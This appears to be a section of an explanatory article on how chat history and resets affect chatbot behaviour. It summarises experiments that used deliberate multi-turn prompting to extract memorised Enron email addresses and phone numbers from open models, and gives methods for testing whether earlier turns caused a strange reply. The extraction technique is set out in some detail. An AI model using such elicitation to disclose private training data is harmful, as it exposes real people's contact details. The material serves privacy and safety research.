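The Gemini conversation about ageing is a possible exception, because the student's last message contained a run of blank lines, which are a kind of repeated token. But the run was probably far too short, and the message also included the word "Listen" and a quiz question, which weren't repeated. Gemini's reply also addressed a "human" directly, which suggests that the chat format still had some influence.

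## Conversation experiments: what earlier turns and resets change

Starting a new chat would end the repeated-word failure, but few conversations contain a long run of one word. Researchers can test what earlier turns do in a more ordinary conversation by running it with and without the history and comparing the replies. Most such experiments measure answer quality, but a recent one measured how much training data the chatbot reproduced.

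### Ten turns with and without the history

Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, tested whether three open models, GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Pythia 12B, would disclose email addresses and phone numbers from the Enron emails. The models were all trained on a public collection that includes those emails. The researchers checked the replies against a list they had made of the 168,202 addresses and 23,878 phone numbers in the emails.

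Each conversation had ten turns. The first message was the start of a real Enron email, and the other nine were fixed messages designed to get contact details from the model. In some conditions, the model received the whole conversation so far at every turn. In others, it received only the current message, which amounts to a reset after every turn.

The researchers varied retrieval separately. With retrieval on, the software added two 120-word passages from Wikipedia to the context at each turn. The Wikipedia text contained none of the listed addresses or numbers, so the model couldn't copy them from there. Each condition had 200 conversations, and the researchers ran the main experiment three times with different random draws.

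They counted a detail only if the model couldn't have copied it:

details counted at a turn = real details in the reply − those in the model's input − those in its earlier replies

If the first message contains a colleague's address, and the model repeats that address and adds a real phone number, only the phone number counts, and only the first time it appears. Between 29% and 53% of the real details in the replies were already in the input. Including them would have roughly doubled the count for GPT-J.

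The table gives the average number of details disclosed per conversation.

| Model | Retrieval | History cleared | Full history | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | On | 0.13 | 0.64 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | On | 0.29 | 1.09 | 3.8 |
| Pythia 12B | On | 0.33 | 1.16 | 3.6 |
| GPT-J 6B | Off | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Off | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Pythia 12B | Off | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.84 |

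With retrieval on, clearing the conversation history cut disclosure by 72 to 79%, but the models still disclosed about one detail in every three to eight conversations.

The difference doesn't come from a few details that the models repeated in many conversations. With retrieval on and full history, the three models disclosed 107, 164 and 189 different details per 200 conversations, compared with 24, 50 and 62 when the history was cleared.

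### One earlier turn is enough

Khaderi and colleagues also tried keeping only the most recent turns. With one turn kept, the model at turn 7 saw turn 6 and the current message. With retrieval on, this was enough to bring disclosure back to 104%, 112% and 125% of the full-history level in the three models. Keeping two, three or five turns made little further difference. (The estimates are noisy. In one of the GPT-J runs, the true figure for one turn could plausibly have been as low as 68%.)

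This differs from lengthening the true opening of a memorised passage, where additional text keeps helping. From turn 3 onwards, the one earlier turn in the model's context no longer included the email that started the conversation. It contained the previous message and the model's reply, which the model had written with the turn before that in its context. Each reply may therefore have carried the style of an Enron email into the context for the next one, and clearing the history would break this chain. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it fits the idea from the theory section that the model treats its context as evidence about the kind of document it is writing.

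If the same holds for commercial chatbots, dropping the oldest part of a long chat would be a poor substitute for starting a new one.

### Retrieval, random passages and short messages

Retrieval itself reduced disclosure by 74 to 83% when the history was cleared and by 26 to 38% when the model had the full history. To test whether the retrieved passages helped by giving the model something relevant to use instead of its memory, Khaderi and colleagues replaced them with two random Wikipedia passages of the same length.

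With the history cleared, the random passages produced 91 to 99.5% of the reduction, so most of the protection, at least in that condition, came from having more text in the context. With full history they produced 47 to 78%, but those figures are too uncertain to show how much the choice of passage mattered. Keeping the history still raised disclosure by a factor of 3.6 to 4.8 when the passages were random.

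Encyclopedia prose may make the model less likely to continue as if it were writing an email, or any added text may weaken the influence of a short message. An earlier experiment by Zeng and colleagues slightly favours the second explanation, because putting random characters before the message also reduced the number of addresses in the output.

With retrieval off, the effect of history varied by model. It nearly doubled disclosure for GPT-J, hardly changed it for Pythia 6.9B, and seemed to reduce it for Pythia 12B. The Pythia 12B result depends partly on how disclosures were counted. With full history, the first email stays in the input throughout, so addresses from it never count. When the researchers also counted details copied from the input, Pythia 12B disclosed about 1.1 times as much with the history as without it.

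The other reason is that some messages were enough on their own to elicit details. Two of the later messages mentioned Enron, and the Pythia models disclosed many details when they had little else in their context. Pythia 12B disclosed an average of 1.87 details per conversation, about 1.3 of them in the last three turns. With greedy sampling, it disclosed three new details in those turns in every conversation.

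Starting a new chat removes the earlier turns, so it can help only to the extent that those turns caused the chatbot to reproduce memorised text. If the user's last message is enough to make the chatbot reproduce the text, sending that message again in a new chat may have the same result.

### How far the result extends

All three models are old base models with at most 12 billion parameters. The software formatted the conversation as a dialogue, but nobody had trained the models to answer as assistants or to refuse requests for private information. In a chat model, the conversation history could affect disclosure in other ways, for instance by making a refusal more or less likely.

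Phone numbers and addresses are also much shorter than the passages in most memorisation tests, and a model can sometimes guess them. Many Enron addresses consist of a first and last name, and longer histories contain more names. With full history and retrieval, 42 to 54% of the counted addresses could have come from words in the input or the reply. When Khaderi and colleagues excluded all these addresses, keeping the history still raised disclosure by a factor of 3.6 to 4.4.

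They made a similar check on phone numbers. Someone who knew the first six digits and guessed the last four would match a real Enron number 4 to 7% of the time. Between 21% and 41% of the new numbers the models produced were real. This is good evidence that memory was involved, although it doesn't show that any particular number was memorised.

The conversations were also deliberate attempts to get contact details. They show how much conversation history can matter when someone is already looking for memorised text, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would appear by accident. For example, a fourfold increase would raise a one-in-a-billion chance to only one in 250 million.

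### Removing the chatbot's earlier replies

Other experiments used newer models but measured the quality of their answers rather than memorisation. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the later messages again with less of the history. GPT-5 then compared these answers with answers written from the full history.

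Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers that were as good or better. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping everything. Quality fell slightly when the history included all the user's earlier messages but none of the chatbot's replies, and substantially when there was no history. About 36% of the later messages made sense without the earlier conversation.

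The researchers also looked for cases where an error in one reply carried over into later ones. In one conversation, the user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked to switch to another, but the model kept a setting that belonged to the first. A classifier found problems of this general kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or about 14%.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and reran 96 of these cases. The problem disappeared in all of them, so the content of the replies seems to matter more than the length of the conversation. In some cases, though, the problem might have disappeared in any rerun, because the researchers had picked replies that had already gone wrong.

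In one rerun, the researchers inserted text into GPT-5.2's earlier replies, and the model apologised for the "unrelated garbage text". A model that treats inserted text as its own could treat a strange paragraph the same way and continue in that style at the next turn.

### Replacing one reply at a time

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, asked which of a model's earlier replies affect its final one. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on tasks such as maths problems and database queries, spreading the details of each task over several messages. They then replayed the user messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged".

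The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, but individual scores moved a lot in both directions. On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

Next, the researchers took 237 conversations in which the model had done badly, replaced one reply at a time, and had the model write all the later replies again. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But replacing most replies made no difference, and about 11% of replacements made the result worse. The effect of replacing a reply had almost no relation to how far it was from the end of the conversation.

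As a control, Li and colleagues also reran the later turns of 40 conversations with one of the models without changing anything. Replacing a reply raised the score by an average of 0.085 compared with these unedited reruns. Across the full set of 237 conversations, the average gain was 0.148 compared with the originals. The two sets of conversations differ, but part of the larger gain probably came from rerunning conversations chosen because they had failed.

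The researchers ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times each. Even at a temperature of 0, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time, so a single replay can be misleading.

These two experiments show that current models' earlier replies can change what they write next. Neither experiment counted memorised text, though, and earlier replies might affect a memorised passage differently from a maths answer.

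### Conversation limits and current advice

After reports of Bing's hostile replies in early 2023, Microsoft required frequent resets. Another post in Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* series announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day. At the end of a session, the user had to click a broom icon to clear the context. Microsoft's reason was again that very long chats could confuse the model, and it added that most users found their answers within five turns.

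Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and added a counter under each reply, and by June the limit had reached 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

*The new Bing*, Microsoft's April 2023 description of its safety measures, calls the problem "conversational drift", meaning replies that become repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone. It doesn't mention memorised text. Microsoft was also changing Bing daily at the time, so even a sharp fall in complaints wouldn't have shown that the turn limit was responsible.

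Companies now allow far longer conversations, but some still recommend starting new ones. Anthropic advises users of its programming tool Claude Code to clear the context between unrelated tasks, and suggests starting a new session with better instructions if they have corrected Claude more than twice on the same problem. This is partly to save money. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that one long session costs more than the same work spread over several short ones.

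According to THE Journal (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that year that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that later training improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but doesn't give the rates before and after.

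Earlier turns can also make a chatbot more careful. An ordinary-looking question may need a different answer if the user has said they are in distress, and a new chat would remove that context. ChatGPT therefore keeps short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations for a limited time in rare, high-risk situations, and can use them in later conversations. A reset also clears any earlier refusal to recite song lyrics, so it could in principle make copied text more likely.

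### Testing a strange reply

The same methods can show whether the conversation history contributed to a particular strange reply. Suppose a disturbing paragraph appears at the end of a 20-turn chat. The tester first searches the chat, including pasted text and retrieved pages, for the same words. If they aren't there, the tester can run four versions of the conversation.

| Version | Text given to the model | Purpose |
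|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Everything before the strange reply | To measure how often it returns |
| Last message alone | The user's final message in a new chat | To measure how often it appears without the history |
| One turn removed | Everything except one earlier turn | To see whether that turn was necessary |
| One turn kept | One earlier turn and the final message | To see whether that turn was enough |

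Each run should generate only the final reply and keep the chatbot's earlier replies unchanged. The strange paragraph has to be left out of the conversation, because otherwise the model could copy it. Asking the same question again later in the same chat would therefore not be a fair test.

The tester also needs to decide beforehand what counts as a recurrence, ideally keeping one count of replies that repeat the same wording, such as 50 matching tokens in a row, and another of replies that are only disturbing in a similar way. As with the case reports, repeated wording suggests memorisation, while a repeated theme suggests newly generated text.

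Everything else should stay the same, including the model version, the hidden instructions and the settings. Alternating between full replays and new chats means a software update would affect both. Web search should be off unless it was on in the original chat, in which case the replays should use the same search results.

Memory should also be off if it was off originally. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models made-up memories about a user along with an unrelated question. For the median model, the memories inappropriately affected the answer in 53% of cases. The researchers had searched for cases likely to cause this, so a normal user should expect a much lower rate, but a new chat with memory on may still not be a clean comparison.

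An ordinary user can only approximate this test. Regenerating the strange reply is close to a full replay, as long as the app doesn't give the model the rejected reply. Developers can supply the earlier turns exactly, but their replay may lack the app's hidden instructions and filters.

### How many tries are enough

Suppose the strange paragraph doesn't return in 30 new chats. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of missing it in *n* independent tries is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, as in the tests on open models. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

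p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

Even if the paragraph doesn't appear in any of 30 tries, it could still appear in about 9.5% of new chats. At that rate, the tester would have a 5% chance of missing it every time.

| New chats without a recurrence | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The next step is to compare this with the full replays. Suppose the paragraph returns in 6 of 30 full replays and in none of the 30 new chats. If the history made no difference, each recurrence would be about equally likely to fall in either group. The chance that all six would fall among the full replays is

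(30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 1.2%

This is good evidence that the history mattered. With three recurrences instead of six, the chance would be about 12%, which is too high to rule out luck.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 39% in the full replays, and zero or several per cent in new chats. The history might have made the paragraph twice as likely or a million times as likely, and 60 runs are too few to tell which.

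The most common result may be that the paragraph never returns in either version. If each replay with the full history has a one-in-1,000 chance of reproducing it, there is a 97% chance that 30 replays will all miss it. This result would not show whether the history mattered. The tester would need about 3,000 replays with the full history to have a 95% chance of seeing the paragraph at least once.

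### Finding the turn responsible

Removing turns one by one takes many more tries. With 19 earlier turns and 30 tries for each, the tester needs 570. If the test for each turn has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 19 independent tests have about a 62% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>19</sup>). Any turn that seems important therefore needs a new set of tries.

Removing a turn can also miss a real cause. Suppose two messages each make the conversation enough like a horror story to bring out the paragraph. Removing either one leaves the other, so the rate hardly changes and neither message looks important. This is a serious possibility because Khaderi and colleagues found that a single earlier turn had almost the full effect. Keeping only one turn at a time would reveal both messages.

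The later replies cause a similar problem. If an early message led the chatbot to adopt a menacing tone, its recorded replies will still have that tone after the tester removes the message. The tester can instead have the chatbot write those replies again, as Li and colleagues did. That measures the whole effect of the early message, but the resulting conversations may differ in many other ways, so the comparison should include reruns with the message left in.

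### Why a passage can disappear without being gone

A large enough test might show that the model reproduces a passage in a fifth of full replays and in none of 3,000 new chats. That would be strong evidence that the earlier turns helped cause this. It wouldn't show that the reset had removed the passage from the model, because every run used the same weights.

This can happen because the chance of starting a passage is separate from the chance of finishing it. Suppose that, with the full history, the model has a one-in-three chance of producing the passage's opening words and a 60% chance of finishing from there. The passage then appears in 20% of replays. If a new chat lowers the chance of producing the opening to one in a million and leaves the finishing chance unchanged, 3,000 new chats will almost certainly not produce the passage.

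In Khaderi and colleagues' experiment, when retrieval was on, Pythia 12B disclosed about three times as many different contact details with full history as without it. Some of the extra details may have been good guesses, but any that the model had memorised were in its weights in both conditions, and clearing the history only made the model less likely to output them.

A more direct way to check whether the model has memorised the passage is to start a new chat with its opening words and see whether the model continues it exactly. A long, distinctive match would show that it has, provided the rest of the passage isn't in the context. Failure would be much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a chat model often can't finish a passage it has recited before, as Nasr and colleagues found with ChatGPT.
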